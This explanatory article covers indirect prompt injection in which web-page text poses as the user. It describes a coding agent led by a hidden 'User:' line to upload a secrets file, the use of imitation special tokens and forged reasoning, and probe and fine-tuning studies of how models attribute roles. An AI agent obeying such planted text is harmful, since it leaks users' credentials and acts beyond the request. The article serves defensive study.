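# Web pages that pose as the user: indirect prompt injection through fake user labels

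## What goes wrong when an AI agent reads a web page with hidden instructions?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. The attacker puts instructions in something the model will later read on the victim's behalf, such as a web page or an email, without breaking into the victim's computer or typing in their chat window. A plain chatbot that obeys such instructions mostly gives a bad answer. An agent can do much more damage because it is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a web fetcher or a command shell and reading what they return.

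In one form of the attack, text in the page is labeled or written to pass for a message from the user, whose instructions the agent should follow. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) calls this role spoofing.

### From request to upload

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to summarise a web page. The programmer's project folder contains a secrets file, often named .env, which holds the passwords and access keys the project needs. The agent can read that folder and run commands through a shell, a program that accepts typed commands. An attacker has hidden a request in the page, beginning with "User:", to send the secrets file to an outside address. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested agents in a similar setup and counted an attack as successful if the agent uploaded the file to a remote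 server.

The model receives the programmer's request together with the developer's standing instructions and a list of the available tools. A language model can only write text, so it requests a web page by writing a tool call, a short structured passage that names the fetcher and gives the page's address. The software around the model recognises the call, stops the model and runs the fetcher. It then adds the text of the page to the end of the conversation and runs the model again on the whole conversation. OpenAI (2025) documents this exchange for gpt-oss, its family of models that anyone can download. These models end a tool call with a marker at which the software stops generation. The software then feeds back everything so far, including the model's earlier reasoning, with the tool's output added.

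The model usually writes the summary next. But it may instead make a second tool call, to the shell, with a command that reads the secrets file and sends the contents to the attacker's address. Unless someone has set the software to ask first, it runs this command like any other, because reading files and contacting servers is ordinary work for a coding agent. Security researchers use the term exfiltration for this transfer of private data to an attacker. The model may well go on to write a good summary, and a programmer who doesn't check the log of tool calls would have no reason to suspect anything.

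The failure in this story occurred between the arrival of the page and the model's next output. The fetcher and the shell worked normally, and the programmer had only asked about a page. The model's input at that point explains how a line of text could have such an effect.

### One stream of tokens

A chat window shows a conversation as separate turns, but the model receives it as one unbroken string of tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, an essay by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) that accompanies their paper, shows a short chat in both forms, side by side. The developer's rules, the user's request, the model's own earlier thoughts and the contents of a stranger's web page are all joined end to end in that string. People can more easily tell their own thoughts from what others say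 because, as Ye and colleagues remark, their thoughts don't come in through their ears.

The software puts a role tag around each piece of text to mark its source. The tags follow a chat template, the fixed format that turns a conversation into tokens. Ye and colleagues work with five roles. System text comes from the developer and sets the rules, user text is the person's request, reasoning is the model's private working-out, assistant text is what the model then produces for others, and tool text is whatever a tool returns. Companies divide the roles a little differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss format also has five, but it separates the developer's instructions from the system message and treats reasoning as a channel of the assistant role.

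In the programmer's case, the stream starts with the developer's rules under a system tag, followed by the one-line request under a user tag, some reasoning, the call to the fetcher, and finally the page under a tool tag. The page may run to thousands of tokens, and the attacker's line takes up a few dozen at most. That line is correctly tagged as tool output, and the tag is the only way to tell the model where the text came from.

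A tag records the channel text came through, which is not quite the same as who wrote it. OpenAI (2024) stated in an early version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, that the application, never the model, sets the role. It described the user role as input from end users or a catch-all for other data. If the programmer had copied the page into the chat window, the attacker's line would have arrived under a genuine user tag, and checking the tag would not have exposed it. A page the agent fetches does not arrive under the user tag, so the agent can use the tag to tell that the line is not from the user.

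If the software around a model is properly written, an attacker can't create a real role tag by typing one. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, works from a numbered list, and the model's makers reserve some of the numbers for special tokens that mark structure. In the gpt-oss format, the special token that opens a message is number 200006, and only the software can put this number into the input. If someone types the written form of that token exactly, the tokenizer turns it into several ordinary tokens for the punctuation and letters. The word that names the role is also an ordinary word, and it works as a role label only because it comes right after the special token.

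By this standard, the attacker's "User:" is just a word and a colon. It does not close the tool message or open a user message, and it does not look much like the tags that do. Edelman and colleagues point out that a model could use a very simple rule to determine the role of any passage, which is to find the most recent special token and read the role named right after it. A two-layer network could do this, and large models have dozens of layers. Nothing an attacker types inside a web page would defeat the rule. But nobody programs it into a model. The model has to learn from training how to interpret the tags, and it may learn a different rule that gives the right answer nearly all of the time.

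Typing a tag achieves nothing, with one exception. Some tokenizers convert the written form of a special token into the real one wherever it appears in the input, so an attacker can create a genuine tag in software that allows this. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relayed a warning about this from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. This is a programming error that can be fixed in code, but a bare "User:" can mislead a model even without the error.

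### Why invisible text arrives anyway

An AI agent can read text on a web page that a human visitor can't see. The file behind a page contains both its words and the styling that tells a browser how to display them, and that styling can hide some of the words. A programmer who opened the page would presumably notice a line asking for passwords if it were visible, but not if the styling hid it. Many fetching tools extract the words and discard the styling, so the agent receives hidden and visible text together, with nothing to distinguish them.

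In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) describes a small home-made test of hidden instructions, run on 15 September 2026. Saxton put up a fake council page about bin collections, planted six instructions in it for any AI that read it, and then asked a multi-agent system about the bins. The instructions were to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and report that a £52 subscription was free. Two of the six never reached a model. The other four arrived as ordinary page text, in the same form as the collection days.

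Saxton asked the question through three routes, one of which was a research agent with shell, file and email access. Each time, the system gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. A later check found no new files, tasks, messages or agents. The test covered one page with one set of wordings on one person's system, so the refusals are weak evidence about agents in general. Saxton does not rely on them either, and expects the next page to use different words. It is harder to dismiss how easily the text reached the model. An attacker must still get the model to act on that text, and a label such as "User:" might help with that.

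### Direct and indirect injection

The attack is older than today's agents. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed how easily an order in the text to be translated could make GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, disregard its translation task. Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Willison (2025) credited the Twitter user @himbodhisattva with coining the name in a post of 13 May 2022.

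Both of them were thinking of SQL injection, an old attack on websites. The site builds a database query by inserting a visitor's entry into prewritten text, and an entry with the right punctuation is run as a command instead of being treated as a value. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the values separately. Willison hoped for something similar from GPT-3, with one input for instructions and another for data, but then learned from a reader that one GPT-3 model already took two inputs and was still vulnerable. Separate inputs offer little protection if their contents end up in one stream. In April 2023 Willison added a note to the post saying that the separation now looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

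Goodside's example is a direct injection, in which the user supplies hostile text to attack a developer's application. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection, in which a third party plants the text and an innocent user's model reads it. They demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search chatbot, as well as on code-completion tools and applications they built themselves. Bing Chat's sidebar could read whatever page the user had open, and instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. An attacker could also send emails for an assistant to process, or persuade people to paste a prepared passage into the chat themselves.

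Greshake and colleagues concluded from these cases that a model which retrieves outside text blurs the line between data and instructions, so that processing a page becomes comparable to running a program written by a stranger. They also noticed that an attacker might only need to state a goal and let the model work out the steps. Some of this was a forecast in February 2023, because most chatbots then had few tools to misuse, but it is almost literally true of an agent that can run shell commands.

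Direct and indirect injection also differ in how much authority the attacker starts with. A hostile user already has the user's authority and only has to get past the developer's rules. Someone who plants instructions in a web page starts with none, because the page reaches the agent through a tool, and would gain authority if the agent mistook the page's text for the user's.

### The instruction hierarchy

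Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI set out an explicit order of precedence in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They complained that language models treated every instruction as if it ran in kernel mode, the state in which an operating system lets code do anything. In their proposed order, system messages come first, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and finally tool outputs.

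Text of low rank can contain reasonable instructions, so the model should not decide whether to follow them by rank alone. If a customer asks a developer's car-sales chatbot to speak Spanish, it should switch to Spanish. If the user wants a basketball score and a web page invites visitors to click for the score, an agent can click. Wallace and colleagues call such instructions aligned with the ones above them. A misaligned instruction contradicts the higher ones or has nothing to do with them. The model should ignore it and carry on, or refuse if it cannot carry on. The attacker's demand for the secrets file has nothing to do with the programmer's request for a summary, so the programmer's agent should summarise the page as if the attacker's line were not in it.

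It would be simpler to ban models from following any instructions in lower-ranked text. Wallace and colleagues grant that this would prevent injections, but they expected it to greatly damage a model's general ability to follow instructions. They still came close to such a ban for web pages, assuming in their first version that every instruction a model encountered while browsing was misaligned. Ye and colleagues state the principle more memorably, saying that tool output should inform but not command.

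Developers now train models to respect this ranking, and *When Context Gets Root (2026)* adds that ordinary training data unintentionally reinforces it. In recorded conversations, the assistant nearly always follows the system prompt, so a model trained on those conversations learns to do the same.

This is also why an attacker would want to pose as the user. Many attacks try to persuade a model to abandon its hierarchy, using an invented emergency or a far-fetched story. Edelman and colleagues stress that role spoofing exploits the hierarchy and leaves it in place. A model that had learned to obey users and disregard web pages without fail might still upload the file if it mistook the attacker's line for the programmer's. Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for this mistake, in which the model treats text from one role as if it came from another.

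### Where the label "User:" came from

Oddly, a typed label such as "User:" can lead an agent to mistake web page text for a message from the user, even though the real user tag depends on a token that no web page can contain. The explanation is that such labels came into use before the tag.

GPT-3 only continued the text it received. Ye and colleagues recall that it might respond to a simple sum with another sum, as if continuing a worksheet. People got around this by putting "User:" before the question and ending the prompt with "Assistant:". The model's training data included many dialogues, so the most likely text after "Assistant:" was an answer.

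Research laboratories also used ordinary text to mark who was speaking. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues got a language model to behave as an assistant by placing 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the real one. They labelled the person's turns "Human:", and the model signalled the end of its own turn by writing the same label. The label was not a reserved token, so it had the same effect whoever typed it. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the paper on DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, came out about two months before ChatGPT and still contains a prompt that introduces a human "called User" and marks each of that person's lines with the typed label. DeepMind's researchers based that prompt on one from *Scaling Language Models*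 (2021), their paper on an earlier model named Gopher.

With the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the labels that people used to type became tags that software inserts and users cannot change. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, the 2023 announcement that opened the model to outside developers, explains that GPT models had traditionally taken unstructured text, whereas the new ones took a sequence of messages with metadata. The input still reached the model as tokens. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, a guide for customers using the same model, says that OpenAI trained the model on special tokens that mark off the parts of a prompt. Engineers added the tool and reasoning roles later, as they needed them. Ye and colleagues call this history "short and hacky", and nobody seems to have planned for the security of an agent with shell access to depend on these labels.

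The tags replaced labels such as "User:", but chat logs, transcripts and several years of published prompts presumably still contain many of them, and in most of that text a user did write the words that follow. A model that has learned this pattern can be misled by a tool message, where anyone may have typed the label. Ye and colleagues found that putting just the word "User" before an attacker's command in a tool message makes the model more likely to represent the command as genuine user text.

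## How does a model tell who wrote a piece of text?

An agent's behaviour gives only a rough idea of who it thinks wrote a line on a web page. If it uploads the secrets file, it may have mistaken the attacker's line for the programmer's, or it may have recognised that the line came from a tool and obeyed anyway. If it refuses, it may have kept track of the source, or it may have seen so many requests for passwords in training that it refuses them from anyone. To separate these cases, Ye and colleagues examined the numbers a model computes as it reads, before it starts to reply.

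They use a role probe, a simple classifier that takes these numbers and estimates which role the model assigns to each token. Their finding about the word "User" came from this probe, and most of their other claims depend on it too.

### What a role probe reads

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At every layer it keeps a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, for each token. Researchers call these numbers activations or the token's hidden state. Ye and colleagues write h_t for the hidden state of token t at a given layer. The model reads from left to right, so h_t can reflect the token and everything before it, including the role tag at the start of the message. The word "tomato" in a user's question and the same word in a web page have different hidden states, and part of the difference may come from the tags.

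A linear probe looks for that part in about the simplest way possible. For each role r it has a list of weights, w_r, with one weight for each number in the hidden state, and a constant, b_r. It multiplies every number by its weight and adds up the results and the constant, which gives one score per role. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(r | h_t) = exp(w_r · h_t + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h_t + b_s)

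The sum runs over all the roles s that the probe can predict. The probe is a multinomial logistic regression. To train it, a researcher adjusts its weights, but not the language model's, until it gives a high probability to the right role on examples where the role is known.

Two of these probabilities matter most for web pages:

Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

Toolness(t) = P(tool | h_t)

Ye and colleagues define a score for each of the other roles in the same way. They call the reasoning score CoTness, after "chain of thought", the usual term for a model's written reasoning. They train a separate probe for each layer and by default report results from the middle of the model, where earlier research found the meaning of a text easiest to read.

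A Userness of 88% is the probe's estimate, not a measure of how sure the model is that a user is speaking. The probe must divide 100% among a fixed set of roles, with no option for "none of these". The scores are most useful for comparison, such as between the same words under two different tags.

### Why real conversations would spoil the measurement

Chat logs record the role of every message, but a probe trained on them can confuse the effect of a role tag with the style of the text. User text has a user tag and also reads like a question or a request, while reasoning has a reasoning tag and also reads like working notes. A probe could label nearly every token correctly by learning what requests look like, without picking up any effect of the tag. If it then gave an attacker's command a high Userness, this would only mean that the command resembles a request, which anyone can see by reading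 it.

The same difficulty comes up whenever researchers probe for features that tend to occur together. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises it for models of speech, where a probe that seems to identify the speaker may rely partly on the acoustics of the recording.

Ye and colleagues put the same text under every tag, so the probe could not use wording to tell the roles apart. They took 250 passages of up to 1,024 tokens from C4 and Dolma3, two large collections of text for training language models, and avoided anything written as a conversation. One snippet in their essay, the heading "Beginners BBQ Class!", could appear under any role. They wrapped each passage separately in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags, which gave about 1,250 sequences, or 1.28 million tokens, for each model.

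The exact form of role tags differs between models. Ye and colleagues defined the tag as every token that a model's chat template strictly requires to open or close a role. They trained the probe only on the hidden states of the passage, not those of the tag. Otherwise the probe could have learned to recognise the tag tokens, and its results would not have shown how a tag affects the words after it.

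Many models also place their reasoning inside the assistant's turn, so assistant text always follows a block of reasoning. If that block were always empty, the probe could learn to measure the distance from the end of the reasoning. Ye and colleagues therefore filled the block with random text of varying length and discarded its hidden states. Because this filler pushed the assistant passages further along in the input, the probe might have identified them by position, so they put a matching amount of filler before the tags for all the other roles.

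The researchers accepted a probe only if it was accurate on neutral passages held out from training and could also identify the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, even though its training data contained no conversations. A probe that passed only the first check might have learned a quirk of the artificial data. All the probes in their later experiments passed both checks.

The check on real conversations is weaker than it looks because style and tags normally agree there. A probe that responded to style would pass as easily as one that responded to tags, and perhaps more easily. To find out which one affects the score, the experimenter has to test text whose style and tags disagree.

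### One conversation under three sets of tags

Ye and colleagues did this first with a short chat about gardening. A user asks gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two gpt-oss models, how to grow tomatoes, and then where a beginner in Austin, Texas should plant them. Before each answer, the model writes private reasoning in clipped notes about what the user wants and how long the reply should be. The researchers ran this conversation through the model three times, changing only the tags.

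With the correct tags, the probe's average "reasoning" score was 85% for the reasoning, 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the assistant's answers. This was a good result for a probe trained only on web text, though it wasn't surprising.

Then they removed all the role tags from the conversation. The text that used to be tagged as reasoning still scored 83% as reasoning (82% in the paper's appendix), even though the probe had learned to tell roles apart only by the effects of tags.

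Finally, they wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, as if someone had pasted it into the chat window. The reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, and the assistant's old answers scored 1% as user text. The table gives each kind of text's average score for its original role.

| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | Everything in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
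| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The Userness of user text rose from 74% to 82% between the correct tags and the last condition, although the text had a user tag in both. Something in its surroundings must have moved the score by eight points. Differences of a few points in these tables therefore don't deserve much weight, but the gap between 2% and 85% does.

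The words were the same each time and the tags had little effect on the scores, so the words must have kept the scores stable. Ye and colleagues attribute this to style, which they define broadly as how a text sounds, including its word choice and syntax.

### User messages inside a tool result

The gardening chat is a single conversation on a single model, and its most striking result is about reasoning. An attacker who plants a fake user request in a web page depends instead on how a model represents user-style text that arrives as tool output.

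Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations from OpenAssistant and ToxicChat, two public collections of messages that people wrote to chatbots. They kept the human messages and had each model write its own replies, so that no model read replies in another's style. They measured the Userness and Toolness of the human messages once under the correct user tags and once with the whole conversation inside tool tags. If the models relied on the tags, then inside tool tags Userness would fall to about zero and Toolness would rise to about 100%.

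They ran the test on four models whose weights are public: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Model | Userness, in user tags | Toolness, in user tags | Userness, in tool tags | Toolness, in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
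| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness stayed between 76% and 88% inside the tool tags, and Toolness stayed below 20%. Moving the messages into a tool result lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points and raised Toolness by 6 to 15, but on every model the probe still rated the text several times more likely to be the user's than a tool's.

The models' own replies kept their original role at least as strongly, scoring between 85% and 98% as assistant text inside tool tags. The probe also recovered the original roles with high accuracy when the text had no tags, where guessing among the three roles would be right about a third of the time. Ye and colleagues measured the scores at every layer of each model, not just the middle ones, and the scores for mistagged text stayed close to those for correctly tagged text.

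This controlled test is the closest to a poisoned web page, but its tool result held a whole chat, in which people wrote as they normally write to a chatbot. In an actual attack, a short command appears in the middle of a long page about something else. Ye and colleagues also applied their probes to 100 such attacks, in which the page contained a passage of forged reasoning and a command to upload a secrets file. The command averaged 51.1% Userness and 32.5% Toolness.

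So the model still represented the command as user text more than as tool text, but by a much smaller margin than in the table. Perhaps the surrounding page provided evidence that the command came from a tool, or perhaps a list of steps for uploading a file sounds less like a typical user message than a homework question does. The paper doesn't separate these explanations. The 76% to 88% figures describe ordinary user messages and may not apply to every command that an attacker hides in a page.

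### One feature with two inputs

Ye and colleagues conclude that a model has a single internal feature, roughly "this is my reasoning", that both a reasoning tag and a reasoning-like style can activate, rather than a separate feature for each. When the tag and the style conflict, the style has the stronger effect. They give the same account of user text. In their essay, they compare this to guessing a stranger's profession from clothes and manner of speaking instead of checking an ID card, which usually works unless the stranger has dressed up to deceive.

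Edelman and colleagues give a small mathematical construction that shows how such a mixture could work, although they designed it for a somewhat different purpose. Their imaginary network has to decide whether the message before it came from the user or a tool. It gives each token x a content score:

ℓ(x) = log( frequency of x in user text / frequency of x in tool text )

The score is positive for tokens that users write more often than tools return, and negative for the opposite. The network averages these scores over nearby tokens to get a content score C for the passage. It also reads the role word in the tag and records it as r, which is +1 for user and −1 for tool. Its verdict depends on the sign of a weighted sum:

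z = (1 − w) · C + w · r

The network classifies text as the user's if z is positive and as a tool's if z is negative. It uses only the tag when w is 1 and only the content when w is 0. In normal conversations, the content signal C and the tag signal r nearly always have the same sign, so almost any value of w gives the right answer and training does little to push w up. An attacker's line in a web page has a positive C and a negative r, so whether the network mistakes it for the user's text depends on w.

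Edelman and colleagues prove that if w is greater than 2M / (1 + 2M) and the other settings are suitably chosen, the tag decides the outcome whatever the text contains. Here M is the largest content score, ignoring sign, that any token can have. If the most informative token is ten times as common in one kind of text as in the other, M is about 2.3 and w has to exceed about 0.82. In these terms, Ye and colleagues claim that real models have learned something like a low w. The formula describes an idealised two-layer network, and nobody has measured a w in gpt-oss, but it shows that a model can read the tag correctly and still reach the wrong verdict.

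It is less certain that tags and style share one feature. In a footnote, Ye and colleagues weaken "the same feature" to overlapping linear projections, which means that the tag and the style both push the hidden state in a direction that the probe measures. Their effects could still differ in other directions, which the probe doesn't measure.

Another, more modest explanation of the gardening result is that the probe learned to detect what sort of text the model predicts will come next. After a reasoning tag, a model that predicts text well should predict clipped notes, even if the text that follows is an advertisement for a barbecue class. Actual notes would lead to the same prediction with or without a tag, so the score would stay high even if the model kept an accurate record of the tag somewhere else. The three-condition experiment can't rule this out. Ye and colleagues also rely partly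 on the finding that the scores predict which attacks succeed, but this doesn't establish whether the measured feature drives the behaviour.

### How much of a trace the tags leave

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some models do keep a usable record of the tags. The researchers placed identical text in an assistant, user or system message and compared the hidden states in 25 open models from 14 developers. In 13 models, but not the other 12, the assistant version differed clearly from the other two, which means that the model's activations marked the message as its own.

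Both gpt-oss models were among the 13. After some reasoning, they could also identify their own messages, even though only the tags marked them as theirs. So gpt-oss-20b can use tags when the wording gives no clue to the author, which is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that style outweighs tags when the two conflict.

An agent that reads a web page, however, must tell one outside source from another, since neither the user's request nor the page is the model's own text. Li and colleagues found much fainter traces of this kind of distinction when they compared user messages with system messages. They measured how far a change of tag shifted the model's next-token predictions, and compared this with the effect of changing one ordinary word in a sentence before the text. Swapping the user tag for the system tag typically had between 1.2 and 2.9 times the effect of changing the word,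 depending on the group of models, which is a small effect for a marker that is supposed to settle who has authority.

The trace can also fade as a message goes on. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between a user message and a system message shrank by half from the first third of the text to the last, while the difference between the model's own message and an outside one stayed as large. Li and colleagues did not test tool messages, but if the trace left by tool tags also fades, a line deep inside a long web page would carry only a weak trace of its source.

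Ye and colleagues found that position, like style, can outweigh a tag for the system role. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system message, correctly tagged, at the hundredth token. The message scored about 5% as system text, while untagged text near the very beginning, which wasn't a system message, scored close to 100%. The probe couldn't have learned this from its training data, where position was the same for every role, so the model presumably learned it from normal conversations, where the system message comes first. The result comes from only one model, but it is hard to explain if the model simply looks up the tag. Position is of little use to someone who plants text in a web page, since the page arrives after the user's request.

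### How far the measurements reach

The four models in the main test have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Ye and colleagues leave larger models to future work. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) have since adapted role probes to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, but these are no bigger, and the purpose was to compare ways of detecting injections. A probe needs a model's activations, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't give to users of their commercial models. Outside researchers therefore have to judge the agents that most people use by how those agents behave.

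The gardening conversation also used a model, gpt-oss-20b, that Ye and colleagues describe as especially good at separating all the roles. In a note to their essay, they report that every model they tried separated user text from assistant text well, but fewer clearly separated reasoning from the other roles. The near-perfect scores for reasoning may therefore not carry over to other models, although the test with user messages does not depend on those scores.

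Another limit is that the probe is linear, so it assumes that each role corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Ye and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that tags, style and plain statements of who is speaking all move the scores as expected. But a probe can be accurate without having found the direction that the model uses. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would obey the system message or the user when the two conflicted. They fitted the probes to Llama-3.1-8B by three standard methods, whose best accuracies were 81%, 92% and 97%. The three directions had little in common, with average similarities between pairs of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The pattern was the same in gpt-oss-20b. These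 probes predict the outcome of a conflict rather than the role of a token, but their results are a good reason not to treat any one probe's direction as the one the model uses to represent "user".

Edelman and colleagues make a more specific criticism, calling the probes of Ye and colleagues an "inconsistent interpretability tool" because they were trained on single messages, while an agent's input is a conversation with many. They rebuilt the probes for two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, tried more than 100 variants on each, and kept the best. Even these were clearly worse at picking out injected text than probes they had trained on whole conversations filled with random tokens. Catching attacks with few false alarms is harder than what Ye and colleagues built their probes to do, and their comparisons between tags don't require it. The criticism gives most reason to doubt the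 exact percentages. It does little to explain how user messages inside a tool result could keep a Userness above 75% on all four models, and Edelman and colleagues themselves agree that models use wording to decide who is speaking. They disagree that models use only wording, since imitated formatting can also mislead models.

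## Do models go by wording or by formatting?

Text on a web page can resemble a user's message in its wording or in its formatting. Edelman and colleagues similarly distinguish two ways a model might keep track of roles. In content-based role tracking, the model infers the sender from a message's style and meaning, so it treats a short instruction as the user's and a block of structured data as a tool's. This works equally well when the conversation has no tags. In structure-based role tracking, the model relies on the tokens that mark a message's start and end and name its role.

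The correct rule is to find the last special token and read the role named right after it. This rule relies on formatting, but so does a faulty rule that accepts any role word that seems to open a message, with or without a special token before it. An attacker who writes "User:" above a command gives the model crude formatting evidence through the label and wording evidence through the command.

### Why training need not produce the correct rule

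The two-layer network that Edelman and colleagues designed on paper can follow either structural rule, depending on a single number. To find the role of a message, the network gives every position j in the stream a score and reads the role at the position with the highest one:

score(j) = κ · j + β · (n_j + s_j + η · f_j)

Here n_j is 1 if the token at position j is a role word such as "user" or "tool", and 0 otherwise. The term s_j is close to 1 if a genuine special token comes right before position j, and f_j is close to 1 if an imitation of one does. The κ term favours later positions, but β is so large that the κ term only matters between positions that are otherwise equal.

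The number η, between 0 and 1, determines how much an imitation marker counts. Edelman and colleagues prove that if η is 0, the network always finds the true role in any conversation up to a fixed length, whatever an attacker inserts in the messages. If η is 1, the network takes the role from the latest role word that follows a marker, real or imitation, and an attacker can insert an imitation marker followed by a role word.

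In a conversation without imitation markers, f_j is zero everywhere and η drops out of the formula. The network gives the same output for every value of η, so training on such conversations cannot correct η. The proof shows that ordinary conversations, however many there are, cannot teach this network to distrust an imitation. It does not show that real models end up with a high η.

Content-based tracking also does very well on ordinary conversations. If the surrounding tokens add little noise, the chance that the network picks the wrong role from wording alone is at most

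exp(−n · μ² / 8M²)

where n is the effective number of tokens it averages over, μ is the average content score per token in favour of the right role, and M is the largest content score that any token can have. With M at 2.3 and μ at 1, for instance, 200 tokens bring this limit below 1%. The rules differ only on text that someone has arranged to mislead them, as the table shows.

| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading wording | Misleading formatting | Both |
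|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by wording | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Read the last role word after any marker, genuine or imitated | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Read the last role word after a genuine special token | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Edelman and colleagues call role spoofing a failure of out-of-distribution generalisation because a model can be almost perfect on the kind of data it learned from and still have learned the wrong rule. The last column also suggests why an attack that imitates both wording and formatting would work on many different models, since it works on models that learned either faulty rule.

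### Asking models who said what

To find out which cues real models use, Edelman and colleagues gave a model a finished conversation and picked a snippet of a few tokens that occurred in it exactly once. They then added a user message asking whether the message containing the snippet was a tool result, and compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No".

One version of the test had misleading content but no imitation formatting. The researchers merged several consecutive messages from ordinary agent conversations into one, so a user's request might appear in the middle of a tool result with nothing marking it as a new message. A model that judges by wording would attribute the request to the user.

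The other version had misleading structure and neutral content. The researchers filled every message with random web text, which gives no clue about who sent it, and inserted fake markers that seemed to end one message and begin another. They tried several styles of fake marker on each model and reported the most effective one.

Gemini 3.6 Flash hardly ever made errors on misleading content but failed on imitation structure. GPT-5.4 made errors more often on misleading content than on imitation structure. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B gave the wrong answer every time in both versions. Edelman and colleagues conclude that models use different mixtures of the two kinds of cue and seldom follow the correct rule.

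The two versions can be compared only roughly. The structure test reports the worst of several attempts per model, so its error rates are not strictly comparable with those for content. The results also seem to depend on how the question is worded. Across the full set of models, those that resisted one kind of cue tended to be misled by the other, but Edelman and colleagues warn that this pattern is probably weaker than it appears. They don't claim that any model uses the same mix of cues in every situation.

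Edelman and colleagues have some evidence that a model's answers to questions about a message are linked to how it treats that message when it acts. When they asked Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B similar questions about tool results with planted requests, the models misattributed part of a result if and only if that part came from an injection that had fooled them.

### Training against misleading wording

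Developers can train a model on examples of attacks, but it might learn to resist them without learning the correct rule. Edelman and colleagues studied this in a toy setting, with a two-layer network small enough to see which tokens it used.

The toy conversations consist of meaningless tokens. User messages draw on one distribution of tokens and tool messages on another. The assistant's replies also come in two kinds, one for replies to the user and one for replies to a tool, so the network can predict a reply well only if it knows who sent the previous message. Training had three phases:

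- **Pretraining** imitated raw web text. In 90% of the documents the messages ran together without any labels, and in the other 10% ordinary tokens marked the start, role and end of each message.
- **Instruction tuning** used clean conversations with genuine special tokens.
- **Adversarial training** added messages whose content came from the other role's distribution, always followed by the reply that suited the true role.

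After instruction tuning, the network was nearly perfect on clean conversations and resisted imitation structure, but misleading content fooled it. Its attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens, went almost entirely to the content just before the reply. After adversarial training, the network handled misleading content well, but imitation structure now fooled it. An attack that combined the two remained effective, though it succeeded slightly less often than before. The network's attention had moved to the latest role word that seemed to open a message, whether the marker was genuine or an imitation.

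The pretraining phase helps explain this. In it, the network learned that ordinary tokens can mark a change of speaker, as real models presumably learn from transcripts with typed labels such as "User:", and nothing in the later phases contradicted this. But the toy attacks used the same tokens that had served as labels in pretraining. The experiment therefore shows how a convention learned in pretraining can survive later training, and it is weaker evidence about imitations that a model has never seen.

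Edelman and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B (trained the finished model a little further) on the "who said what" task, making one version to resist misleading content and another to resist imitation special tokens. The table gives the share of correct answers on attacks that were not in either version's training data.

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitation structure |
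|---|---|---|---|
| Clean conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other imitation formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each version became perfect at handling the kind of cue it was trained on, including in unfamiliar examples, but almost none of this carried over to the other kind. The model trained against imitation structure rejected every imitation but got every question with misleading content wrong. It had therefore not learned to rely on special tokens, because a model that did would have resisted both.

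These models only answered questions about who sent a message, so the table doesn't show how they would behave as agents. Its results are still a plausible explanation for why a model might resist many familiar injections but obey a fake user message. Developers may have trained the model on attacks that rely mainly on wording.

### Obeying the page as often as the user

A test of role spoofing has to account for requests that a model would refuse from anyone. AgentDojo, a public test environment for prompt injection, includes some openly malicious tasks, such as forwarding a security code from the user's email to a stranger and then deleting the message. An agent that doesn't complete such a task may have refused because of its content, or tried and failed, without recognising where the request came from.

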